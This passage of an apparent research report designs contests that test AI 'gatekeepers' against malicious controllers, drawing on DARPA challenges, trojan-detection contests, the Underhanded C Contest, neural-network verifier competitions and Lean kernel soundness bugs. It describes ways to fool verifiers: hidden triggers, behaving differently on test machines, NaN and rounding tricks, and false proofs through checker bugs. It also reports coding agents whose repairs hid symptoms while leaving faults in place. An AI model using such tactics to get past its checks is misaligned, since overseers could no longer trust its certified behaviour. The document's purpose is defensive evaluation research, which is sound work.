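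Nor could teams fire for free any longer. DARPA multiplied each team's points on a project by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the fraction of its submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, and at 50% it lost about 6%. At 20% it lost 41%. The company Theori lost 16.3 points in this way and finished third, 8.7 points behind the runner-up, though it would have been second without the penalty. Repeated proofs of the same flaw carried no penalty, and after its scheduler crashed, one system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

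DARPA also wrote rules against some evasions that a formula might miss. It banned "superman" defences, such as fixing a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory, along with malicious patches and attempts to exploit the scoring algorithm. It also reserved the right to have people review submissions after the round.

The human review was necessary. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two coding agents built on 2025 models, then had security experts read the repairs that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's repairs and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected repairs hid the symptom but left the fault in place, and one produced the wrong colours at the edges of an image. Even the more accurate finalists got 16–21% of their repairs wrong.

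The scores are a poor guide to technical skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. One version of Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably contributed to two leading systems falling out of contention, even after three unscored practice rounds. A gatekeeper contest with automated red teams would probably have similar reliability problems, so its organisers should record enough about each system to tell whether an attack failed because of a server fault.

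The seven systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted. But the contest left out the part of the Cyber Grand Challenge most like a gatekeeper match, in which an opponent studies a particular defence and tries to get around it. Zhang and colleagues suggest including attacks on competitors' patches in a future edition.

### Rules that carry over to malicious controllers

A gatekeeper contest could use reference attacks without the problem that led DARPA to drop them. DARPA's reference attacks exploited details of a program, so they could stop working when defenders changed the program. A controller that pumps 0.10 m into the water tank at every step will overfill it under any gatekeeper that doesn't intervene. The organisers could therefore write a set of harmful controllers and run all of them against every gatekeeper. A blue team would then have to defend the plant even if the red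 teams were weak or spent their time elsewhere. The organisers would still need red teams to find bugs in particular verifiers, because a controller that exploits such a bug would stop working once somebody fixed it.

The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge knew that the 62 services no team proved vulnerable were flawed, because they had planted the flaws. If no red team breaches a gatekeeper, the contest's organisers don't know whether it is flawed. They could add a few gatekeepers with hidden, deliberate errors, which would at least show how often the red teams find an error that exists.

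The equivalent of availability here is the share of benign controllers' requests that the gatekeeper permits. Organisers could multiply a blue team's score by that share, as DARPA did, instead of only using it to screen out useless gatekeepers before the match. They might also copy DARPA's penalty for inaccurate submissions, because a red team can test controllers on its own copy of the gatekeeper and has little reason to submit one it knows will fail. DARPA's penalty curve is gentle enough that a team could still submit some controllers that are unlikely to succeed.

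Price and colleagues advise organisers to test a scoring rule beforehand on imaginary teams, including one that does nothing and one that only defends. They also regret not publishing exactly how they measured performance. Hoping to prevent cheating, they let teams run trial games instead, and some teams guessed the method wrong. Shellphish's own measurements differed from the official ones by about 10%, twice the performance loss allowed without penalty. A blue team should likewise know exactly how the organisers will measure its refusals and delays.

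The referee has to be able to repeat a run, and DARPA's treatment of random numbers would suit a gatekeeper contest. The organisers generated the numbers from a starting value, or seed, so that the same inputs gave the same result. Thompson and Vidas explain that DARPA and all the teams contributed to the seeds and committed to their contributions in advance, so that nobody could predict or steer the outcome. The organisers also ran every submission in a full simulation of the contest's computers and watched for attempts to subvert those computers. They found none, but with millions of dollars at stake they could not have assumed that nobody would try. A gatekeeper contest could add the same monitoring to its sandbox for submitted code.

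### Rules that do not carry over

Each finalist in 2016 had to attack, defend and decide when to repair its programs. A gatekeeper contest would separate the attackers from the defenders and freeze the gatekeeper before the match, so the penalty for replacing a program would have no purpose. Defenders would also have less reason to plant back doors in a defence, because no other team would run it. But with a frozen gatekeeper, the contest couldn't test how well the designers respond to a breach. A second match against a repaired version could test this.

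In 2016, Rubeus's decoy was a defensive trick in which a program recognised the machine it was running on and behaved differently there. The same trick is an obvious attack for a malicious controller, which could behave well on the verifier's test machine and badly on the plant. The organisers should allow this attack. It would defeat a verifier that relies on trial runs, but should fail against one that proves what the controller will do for every possible input, provided that those inputs include whatever the controller uses to recognise its surroundings.

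Price and colleagues also recommend that organisers avoid scoring by elapsed time. Small differences in how computers scheduled work changed their results, and they got repeatable timings only after moving all their infrastructure to a different operating system and tuning it. A gatekeeper contest can't follow this advice completely, because a run-time gatekeeper has to answer before each action is due, and red teams should be able to exploit late answers. The organisers could give the simulated plant its own clock and advance it by a fixed amount for each unit of computation the gatekeeper uses.

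The test for a successful attack is the hardest part of the Cyber Grand Challenge to transfer to a contest for AI verifiers. In the 2016 final, leaking four bytes was enough to count as a success. Even for software, a simple test can go wrong. In the qualifier, an attack succeeded if it made the program crash, and Shellphish found that at least one team had replaced crashing instructions with an orderly exit. An attack still stopped the service, but the program had not technically crashed, so the team collected its defence points.

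A plant offers many more opportunities of this kind. Overflows vary in size and duration, so the organisers would have to decide whether a level of 4.01 m for one step counts the same as 4.5 m for an hour. They would also have to decide which harms count among those that don't breach the tank's limits, such as a worn-out pump, or a level kept so low that the town lacks water to fight a large fire. If the organisers adopt the blue team's specification as their definition of harm, no red team can score by showing that the specification was too weak.

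The organizers need to make these decisions before the match. In the AI Cyber Challenge, if a dispute arose during a round, DARPA could give the teams 24 hours to consider the issue and then have them vote. That is reasonable when all the teams are competing at the same task. In a gatekeeper contest, the result of a vote on whether a flooded basement counts as harm would probably depend only on whether there were more red teams or blue teams.

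## What happened when contestants were asked to submit malicious work?

A few earlier contests have asked entrants for malicious work, as a gatekeeper contest would. Entrants have submitted neural networks with hidden behaviour, innocent-looking code with a deliberate flaw, and chip designs with a back door. (The back doors that teams hid in their Cyber Grand Challenge patches are not useful evidence here, because no rival ever ran one.) The results of these contests show how entrants behave under such rules, but nearly all of the contests took place before 2025, so the results do not measure what today's attackers or detectors can do.

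### Neural networks with hidden triggers

A neural *trojan* is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*, and then it gives whatever output the attacker chose. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest on finding and hiding trojans, hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Seventy of the 193 teams that joined made submissions.

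In the evasive-trojans track, each entry was a set of 200 small networks that read handwritten digits. The organisers assigned each network a trigger and the digit it had to output when the trigger was present. Their server could then check automatically that an entry was malicious by adding the triggers to test images and requiring a success rate above 97%.

The server measured stealth by running three detectors on the 200 networks and on clean networks that the entrants had never seen. One detector, MNTD, was a classifier that the server trained afresh on part of each entry, so its training data included networks made by the same method. The organisers measured each detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen trojaned network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector would get 100%, while random guessing would get about 50%. A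 team's score was the highest AUROC among the three detectors, and the team with the lowest score won.

Networks with standard trojans scored 94.1%, and the organisers' own stealthier version scored 73.9%. The top three teams got 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%.

These scores slightly overstate the entrants' success, because the organisers overlooked a flaw in the scoring. The rules rewarded any reduction in AUROC, but an AUROC of 30% is no better for an attacker than 70%, since a defender can reverse the detector's verdicts. Entrants therefore had a reason to push two of the detectors below 50%, which made their trojaned networks look cleaner than the clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the organisers' trojans after allowing for this, and that MNTD did no better than chance. Measuring each detector's distance from 50% would have removed the incentive.

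The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) closed its evasive track on 24 October and opened a final round on 2 November, in which defenders could use newly developed detectors. The organisers made 1,000 networks for this round, half of them with trojans, using the method of the team that had scored 52.6%. Three established detectors scored between 49% and 60%, but two teams' new detectors scored 100%, and the attackers had no chance to respond.

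One of the two perfect detectors classified networks directly from their weights. Mazeika and colleagues thought this was good news for defenders because it suggested that it is hard to insert a trojan without detectably changing the weights. But the networks in the final round had only five layers.

### TrojAI

TrojAI tested detectors on a much larger scale, but its organisers made the malicious networks themselves. It was a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and its challenge rounds ran from 2020 to 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final findings. The organisers trained 19,264 models and put trojans in about half of them. Most of the models classified images or processed text. Another 1,912 were trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions in simulated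 worlds, so they were the most like controllers.

The organisers knew which models had trojans, but they also had to make sure that the detectors weren't reacting to something else. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two road signs can look as if it has a trojan, and false alarms of this kind were a problem throughout the programme. The organisers therefore set a minimum accuracy for the models. They also trained many models to ignore a trigger in the wrong place or on the wrong kind of object, so that only the exact trigger worked. Another 28,235 models missed the accuracy standard or were surplus.

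Each team packaged its detector as a program, which the organisers ran on hidden models with no internet connection and nobody from the team present. This kept people from solving the problem by hand, which they could have done under the simpler arrangement of sending the models to the teams. Teams could improve their detectors between rounds, and the organisers tried to make each round harder. The organisers also ran the detectors on the public training models, to see how much of a detector's success came from memorising the quirks of those examples.

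High detection scores in some rounds partly reflected how clumsily the organisers had inserted the trojans. In one round on language models, they had trained the trigger phrases in so heavily that a model would often complete the whole phrase after its first word. This made the trojans very easy to detect, and the organisers had to find a subtler method. In later rounds they added trojans to pre-trained networks, which changed the weights very little and also made detection easier in some ways.

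The most successful detectors worked backwards from a model to an input that would trigger its trojan, which took a lot of computation. Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in the weights were faster and did well on small models, but were much less effective on large ones. This makes the 2022 result look less encouraging for defenders. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until their designers did substantial further work. No team found a way to remove a trojan completely and be sure it was gone.

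Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, although only 194 of the programme's models came from its language-model rounds. They also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these in the same way as a planted trigger.

### Code that looks innocent

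The Underhanded C Contest, founded by the engineer Scott Craver, asks programmers to write code that secretly misbehaves but that other programmers would trust after reading it. In 2015 Craver ran it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons.

The Underhanded C Contest (2015) in effect asked entrants to write a malicious verifier, as part of a warhead detector. In the contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle their warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that each warhead is real, but the radiation readings would reveal secrets. A program therefore compares each reading with a reference and outputs only "yes" or "no". An entry had to work correctly in general but output "yes" for a fake warhead under special conditions that the host country could arrange.

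Each entrant explained the trick in a separate file, so that the judges could read the code first without knowing what was wrong with it. The judges assessed stealth subjectively. They gave points for short, readable code and for flaws that the author could pass off as an honest mistake, with extra points for humour or irony. The judges knew that every entry was malicious, so the contest could not measure how often such code would get past a reviewer who assumed it was written in good faith.

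Craver (2016) reports in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that about a third of the more than 40 entries used the same trick, which relied on a comparison failing to catch an undefined number, so the contest tested far fewer than 40 different ideas. The judges marked down triggers that the host country could not realistically produce, such as impossibly strong radiation. They were less sure about triggers that involved tampering with the computer, such as changing its clock. Inspection experts told them that such tampering was hard to rule out because of who would have physical custody of the machines.

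Two parts of the winning program, by Linus Åkesson, read the same numbers in different formats. This made a fake warhead look much like a real one without any tampering. The rest of the program's 60-odd lines were an ordinary comparison.

The contest had no defending team, so nobody could improve a defence between rounds. At the time there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms-control software, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. The contest also predates AI code review, so its results can't show whether a current tool would miss the same flaws.

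### Malicious chip designs

The 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge is the contest most like a gatekeeper match, because red teams tried to get malicious circuits past a single checker, FANCI. FANCI looks for parts of a circuit that almost never affect the output, since attackers usually keep a back door dormant so that it survives testing. For each input, it estimates the fraction of cases in which changing that input would change the result.

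Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues describe the contest in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*. FANCI detected one back door that was triggered by a secret 66-bit code. Changing one bit of the code has an effect only when the other 65 are correct, which happens in one case out of 2⁶⁵.

The red teams wrote their own designs, with exactly one back door in each. An undetected back door earned one point if it was active most of the time, and up to five if it was stealthy enough to get through high-quality testing. The blue team had about three days for all the designs and spent about an hour of manual work on each. It caught every stealthy back door but missed most of the often-active ones, because FANCI looks only for circuits that are rarely used. Waksman and colleagues expected ordinary testing to catch the back doors FANCI missed, though they noted that some relied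 on signals that testers may neglect. They had built FANCI and served as the blue team, so the assessment was not independent.

In 2014, however, Zhang, Yuan and Xu showed in *DeTrust* that attackers could redesign stealthy trojans to evade FANCI, and that the possible fixes needed a great deal of computation.

A contest held in 2022 and 2023 reversed the roles, with three experts recruited by the organisers as the red team and the contestants as the defending blue teams. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues report the results in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. The blue teams defended the physical layouts of six cryptographic circuits by leaving as little room as possible for trojans, which are malicious extra circuitry. Fourteen teams registered, but only four submitted valid layouts for all six circuits. The organisers kept the 36 trojans secret so that the blue teams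 could not tailor their defences to them. An attack succeeded fully if the altered layout still met all the timing and manufacturing rules, which software could check.

The blue teams could keep improving their layouts during the contest, but the organisers did not let the red team improve its methods, so that the defenders would not face changing attacks. After the contest, the red team developed better methods and attacked the top three teams' layouts again. With some repairs by hand, about 84% of its attacks fully succeeded, compared with about 45% using the contest methods. The number of attempts that broke a rule fell most sharply on the winning team's layouts.

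### Proving that an entry is malicious

A blue team in a gatekeeper contest should get no credit for refusing a controller that would have done no harm, so the referee needs a way to tell whether a refused controller was dangerous. The Trojan Detection Challenge assigned the triggers, which makes this easy to check but prevents red teams from inventing their own. The Underhanded C Contest let entrants choose their triggers, so judges had to decide which ones were realistic. One runner-up never explained how the host country would set off the flaw.

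Hardware contests require more evidence. In the AI Hardware Attack Challenge at CSAW, a student cybersecurity event, teams use generative AI to add trojans and other flaws to open-source chip designs. CSAW (2023) required a report on each flaw with simulation results, proposed exploits and the team's conversations with the AI. In 2025 the teams added trojans to an encryption circuit at three levels of difficulty, and a team from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur, won. According to CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025), the organisers checked automatically that the circuit's basic function still worked, then judged the entries by hand. They offered extra points for achievements such as the most creative use of AI, which a team could earn without making its trojan harder to find. CSAW has also suggested a task in which the trojan must evade the best available detectors,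 which would reward stealth directly.

At Hack@DAC, the organisers plant flaws for the contestants to find. The 2023 finalists had 48 hours to find and exploit as many as they could, according to SIGDA's *2023 Hardware Security Challenge Contest* (2023). *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) lists what hardware contests may ask for as proof of a flaw: the faulty component, the security property it violates, the steps that trigger it, evidence from a simulation or formal analysis, the consequences and a proposed repair.

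Most of that list would also suit a malicious controller. For the water tank, a red team could give the referee a sealed file with the starting level and the sequence of demands that make its controller misbehave. The referee would first run the controller with the gatekeeper disconnected. If the tank overflows, the controller is dangerous, and the blue team earns credit if its gatekeeper prevents the overflow in a second run. Some controllers may cause harm only through the gatekeeper, for example by exploiting how it switches to the fallback. These would look harmless in the first run, so the referee should still count any breach they cause in the second.

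The controller's author has to supply the trigger, because it can be very hard for anyone else to find. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the best detectors told trojaned networks from clean ones almost perfectly. But in a separate track on locating triggers, the winning team's predictions had only a 28.4% overlap with the triggers' true positions.

The referee should also judge a controller by what it does, whatever its author intended. TrojAI's natural trojans suggest that even an honestly trained controller could have a dangerous trigger, and the gatekeeper would still have to stop it.

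### Which side moves last

The defenders moved last in the Trojan Detection Challenge and won completely. In the chip-layout contest, the attackers moved last and nearly doubled their success rate. The result of a single round therefore depends as much on which side was free to adapt as on the strength of the defence. A second round, with new controllers from the red teams and a repaired gatekeeper, would give each side a chance to adapt.

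A gatekeeper that relies on proof should be less sensitive to changes in attackers' methods than the detectors were. The detectors looked for signs of a trojan, which can change whenever the methods do. The tank's gatekeeper checks only where the next action could take the level, so a new kind of trigger doesn't affect the check. If such a gatekeeper stops every controller in one round and fails in the next, it probably already had the fault in the first round.

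But a blue team might add a component that learns from examples, such as a filter that rejects controllers resembling earlier malicious ones. The filter could raise the team's score without making the tank any safer, because it might only have learned to recognise how the red teams build their networks. Organisers could check for this by asking each red team for a harmless twin of its controller, built in the same way but without the trigger. A gatekeeper that rejects both twins may be reacting to how the red team builds its controllers, and the referee should count the rejection of the harmless one against it. *A study on the effectiveness of Trojan detection techniques* describes an earlier Embedded Systems Challenge that used a similar mixture. The red team put trojans into some variants of a design and left the others clean, and seven blue teams had to sort them.

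## How can the verifier itself be wrong?

The tank's gatekeeper stops every kind of trigger only if the verifier is correct. A verifier can accept a controller that violates the specification even when the specification and the world model are correct. The usual causes are coding errors, rounding errors and missing checks.

A very small coding error can let through a request that should be refused. The tank's gatekeeper permits an inflow u only if h + u − 0.02 ≤ 4.0. A programmer might instead write the reverse test, which refuses u if h + u − 0.02 > 4.0. The two rules are the same in ordinary mathematics, but computers have a special value, "not a number", for results such as 0 ÷ 0, and every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with it is false. If a controller requests that value, the original rule refuses it and the reversed rule lets it through. Many entries in the 2015 Underhanded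 C Contest used this trick. The fix is to write every check so that it refuses anything unexpected.

Rounding errors arise because computers normally keep only about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶. For the tank, these errors are far too small to matter, and the blue team could allow for them by stopping at 3.999 m instead of 4.0 m. But a large neural network performs millions of operations, and an attacker may be able to arrange them so that the errors grow.

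A verifier is missing a check when it relies on something that nobody confirmed. For instance, a proof checker might skip one part of a proof because its programmers assumed that another program had already checked it. Honest users may never notice, because their tools always produce that part correctly.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Suppose that a small network controls the tank, and the blue team wants to prove that it never adds more than 0.08 m in a step while the level h is between 2 and 3 m. The network computes two intermediate values,

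p = max(0, h − 2) and q = max(0, 3 − h)

and then outputs u = 0.05(p + q). Anywhere in this range p + q is exactly 1, so the network always adds 0.05 m. The verifier can't discover this by trying every level, because there are infinitely many.

*Bound propagation* sends the whole range through the network at once. If h is between 2 and 3, then p is between 0 and 1, and so is q. Their sum is between 0 and 2, so u is between 0 and 0.10 m. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.08 m, because the calculation doesn't account for q shrinking as p grows.

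*Branch and bound* then splits the problem into smaller pieces. Between 2 and 2.5 m, p is at most 0.5 and q is at most 1, so u is at most 0.075 m. Between 2.5 and 3 m, p is at most 1 and q is at most 0.5, which gives the same bound on u. Since u stays below 0.08 m in both halves, the proof is complete. If the bound had been too high in one half, the verifier would have split that half again.

The leading tools use linear functions of the input as bounds instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connection between p and q. They can also split on whether a neuron is active. Many tools begin with a quick search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the rule, since finding one makes a proof unnecessary. If time runs out, the tool returns "unknown", which a gatekeeper should treat as a refusal.

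The method is sound on paper, but a program that skipped the upper half of the range, or used the wrong formula for one type of neuron, would report a proof that does not exist. Rounding errors can have the same effect. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used them to build networks whose real behaviour differed radically from what a leading verifier calculated. They could also add a back door that the verifier missed completely. Very small changes to the network's weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected other numerical attacks to work. Their networks are probably the closest precedent for a red team's submission, because they were malicious and designed to fool a verifier.

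A more general fix is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the true one. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, describe its bounds as sound under computer arithmetic. Outward rounding makes the bounds slightly looser, so the verifier may need more splits to finish a proof.

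### Planted counterexamples

Verifiers are hard to test on difficult networks because nobody knows the right answers. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, no participant found a counterexample in one set of image-recognition problems, and the tool Marabou reported proving all of them. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

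Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a remedy. They trained 26 networks of various designs to give wrong answers on inputs chosen in advance, and to resist the usual search methods everywhere else. They discarded any counterexample that a stronger search could find. This left 206 planted counterexamples, so a verifier that claimed a proof on any problem containing one was certainly wrong. They also included ordinary problems with nothing planted, so that developers could not assume every proof was false.

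SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Huan Zhang, who co-created SoundnessBench, also helped to develop α,β-CROWN and advises its team. The benchmark's networks resemble a red team's submissions because each has a hidden input that makes it misbehave. But Zhou and colleagues designed them to test any verifier, so a red team that targeted one verifier would probably find more bugs.

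### VNN-COMP 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the latest edition, in which eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving the property or finding a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong result, and gets nothing for "unknown". One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, so answering raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

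One group of problems is close to a gatekeeper's work. For nine control tasks, each described by two to six numbers, the tool must check whether a neural safety certificate holds throughout the permitted range. Other problems are hard even for the best tools. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5% of 60,000 image-recognition problems when the organisers gave it up to 1,000 seconds for each.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must produce it, and the organisers run the network on that input. In earlier years they accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, to allow for rounding. One tool could therefore prove a property correctly while another "refuted" it with an input the property did not cover, and both could be right under the rules.

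In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the required value by 0.0001 or less, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not count the result against a rival that had claimed a proof. They acknowledge that these rules don't settle every case, because they also round numbers when they run the network themselves. A gatekeeper's referee will have the same problem when a controller takes the tank to 4.0000001 m.

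The organisers published a count of incorrect results for the main track:

| Tool | Final place | Correct answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

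The last column includes cases in which a tool claimed a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample, so it is not a count of false proofs. In a gatekeeper, such an error could block a safe controller but would not let a dangerous one through. Most of Agate's 955 entries are probably of this kind, since the organisers credited it with no counterexamples. Agate's developer describes it as an early version still in progress.

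The count could also be too low, because a false proof loses a tool 150 points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise it earns 10. The 2026 problems included a set based on SoundnessBench and another, SAT ReLU, made from 100 logic puzzles with known solutions. Ladner and colleagues say they will consider using such known answers to judge the tools in future.

Five tools gave no incorrect results, including Vibecheck, which finished second, and PyRAT, which finished third. Vibecheck's developers had AI write its code from informal instructions ("vibe coding"), and it gave 3,108 correct answers. AI-written verifiers can evidently compete with the best. But nobody designed the problems to fool Vibecheck specifically, so its clean record is little evidence of how it would do against a red team.

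### Proof checkers and their kernels

Proof assistants limit the amount of code that users must trust. In Lean, the most widely used proof assistant for AI-written proofs, this code is a small program called the *kernel*. Search programs, libraries and AI models can help to find a proof, but the kernel checks every step of the complete proof. A fault outside the kernel should at worst prevent someone from finishing a valid proof.

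A fault in the kernel can be much more serious than a rounding error, which usually affects only borderline cases. Logicians use "False" for a statement that can never hold, and any other statement follows from it. If an attacker can get the kernel to accept a proof of False, every certificate becomes worthless, because the attacker can prove anything, including that a controller which always adds 0.10 m will never overfill the tank.

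Lean's developers fixed two such faults within a week in July 2026. Lean (2026) described the earlier one in its release notes of 22 July. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

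The other fault did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1, whatever the starting number. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Kumar's proof exploited a missing check in the kernel rather than giving a counterexample. While processing certain complicated data types, the kernel dropped part of a definition before checking it, so an attacker could put something invalid there.

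Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls this an error in the program, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda examined the part that the Lean kernel skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated fault: it failed to check a name elsewhere in the proof. The false proof was built to exploit both faults. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

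More faults soon came to light. Lean's release notes of 10 August list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected comparator. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had helped to find several of them with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. By Lean's update of 21 August, he had used OpenAI's internal models to find three more routes to a proof of False:

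- The kernel saved the results of earlier comparisons and combined them, so its answer to a question could depend on which questions it had already answered.
- The kernel treated one kind of malformed expression as harmless when it should have rejected it. Nanoda made the same mistake.
- A counter in the software underneath the kernel could overflow and corrupt the computer's memory, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.

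The same update replaced old versions of an arithmetic library whose bugs could, in rare cases, make Lean produce incorrect results. Even a flawless kernel can give wrong results if the software it relies on is faulty. In September the security company Trail of Bits described a related problem in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). An error in how Lean handled text made it accept a nonsensical proof, although the kernel's logic was not at fault.

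According to Lean's release notes of 14 September, the three faults that Selsam reported require deliberately constructed input, so they do not matter to people who check only their own work. They matter a great deal in a gatekeeper contest, where every certificate would come from an opponent, whether a person or an AI system. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, recommends extra tests before relying on Lean code that an AI system wrote.

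For now, a person may still be able to spot the cheating. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an online post about a wager, notes that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could see that it exploited a bug, and so could the AI model Claude. The wager is on whether, within a year, a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny. But a gatekeeper that must approve controllers automatically can't depend on someone reading each certificate.

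### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers for Lean proofs and publishes the results. In late November 2026 its tests included 97 invalid proofs, which a checker should reject, and 150 valid ones, which it should accept. Another 30 tests were corner cases with no expected answer and did not count towards correctness. A checker may decline a test if it lacks a feature the test requires.

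Lean ranks checkers by how few invalid proofs they accept. Ties go to the checker that rejects fewer valid proofs, then to the one that checks Lean's main mathematics library faster, and finally to the one that declines fewer tests. A checker written in COBOL rejected 21 valid proofs but accepted no invalid ones, so it ranked above a much faster checker that accepted one invalid proof. VNN-COMP penalizes false proofs less heavily, since a tool can offset one with fifteen correct answers. The stricter rule makes sense for a proof checker because accepting one invalid proof may be enough to prove anything.

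In late November, 9 of the 36 listed checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97. But the tests include known exploits, such as the one behind the Collatz disproof, and developers can download most of the tests and correct their checkers. A perfect score therefore shows that a checker resists known attacks, whereas a red team would look for new ones.

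### How much a second checker helps

Lean's developers recommend using several independent checkers because disagreement between them exposes bugs that no single checker would catch alone. If two checkers each accept one in 1,000 faulty proofs and their mistakes are unrelated, a faulty proof picked at random has a one in a million chance (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) of getting past both.

The risk is the chance that the red team will find a usable fault in each checker before the match ends. The figure of one in a million doesn't measure this, because it assumes that proofs are picked at random, whereas an attacker needs only one false proof that passes both checkers and will search for it deliberately.

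Suppose this chance is 20% for each checker, the faults are unrelated, and the team can always combine two faults in a single proof. The team's chance of beating both checkers is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the second checker reduces the risk by a factor of five instead of a thousand. If a stronger team has a 90% chance against each checker, a second checker reduces its chance of success only to 81%, and a third to 73%.

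Two checkers give less protection if they share faults. If the team still has a 20% chance of beating each checker, but this includes a 5% chance of finding a fault that both share, its chance of beating both rises from 4% to about 7%. Checkers can easily share faults when one developer follows another's code. De Moura notes that lean4lean, another Lean checker, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. Checkers written separately in different languages can also share a fault, as when Lean and nanoda both accepted the malformed expression in August.

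The assumption that a team can always combine two faults is pessimistic, because exploiting each fault may require a very different form of proof. The Collatz disproof shows that combining faults is sometimes possible. Lean's release notes of 28 July warn that an attacker can combine this type of fault with unrelated bugs in an outside checker, and advise anyone who may receive malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date as well.

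Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further faults that OpenAI's system had found by then. In August, it also caught both exploits of the saved-comparison fault. These were demonstrations by the people who reported them, not attempts to pass off false proofs as real, so they do not quite refute Paulson's claim. But they show that a second checker would have stopped several attacks that worked against the official kernel.

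A second checker can't help if a proof is valid but proves the wrong statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) got six kernels to correctly accept a valid proof of a misleading version of a famous conjecture.

### Smaller, verified and better-protected checkers

Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and de Moura confirmed that these were the source of the Collatz bug. In HOL Light, an older proof assistant, the developers derive such types from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't lead to a contradiction. The derivations are laborious, but somebody has to do them only once, which seems worthwhile for a checker that must withstand a red team.

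Developers can also prove that the checker is correct. Candle, for example, is a verified version of HOL Light. Kumar helped write Candle, and he published the Collatz disproof as part of the launch of a company that uses it, so he had a commercial reason to draw attention to Lean's weakness. Lean's nearest equivalent is lean4lean, whose developer, Mario Carneiro, is proving that its kernel follows Lean's theory. Carneiro had not yet reached the data types that caused the Collatz bug, and de Moura believes he would have found the bug when he tried to finish that part of the proof.

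Such a proof covers only the parts of the system that it models. A proof that a kernel follows Lean's theory would not rule out the overflowing counter, which was in the software beneath the kernel. Another program must also check the proof about the checker, and a fault in that program could hide a fault in the checker. An attacker would then have to find faults in both, which is harder, but the trusted computing base is never empty.

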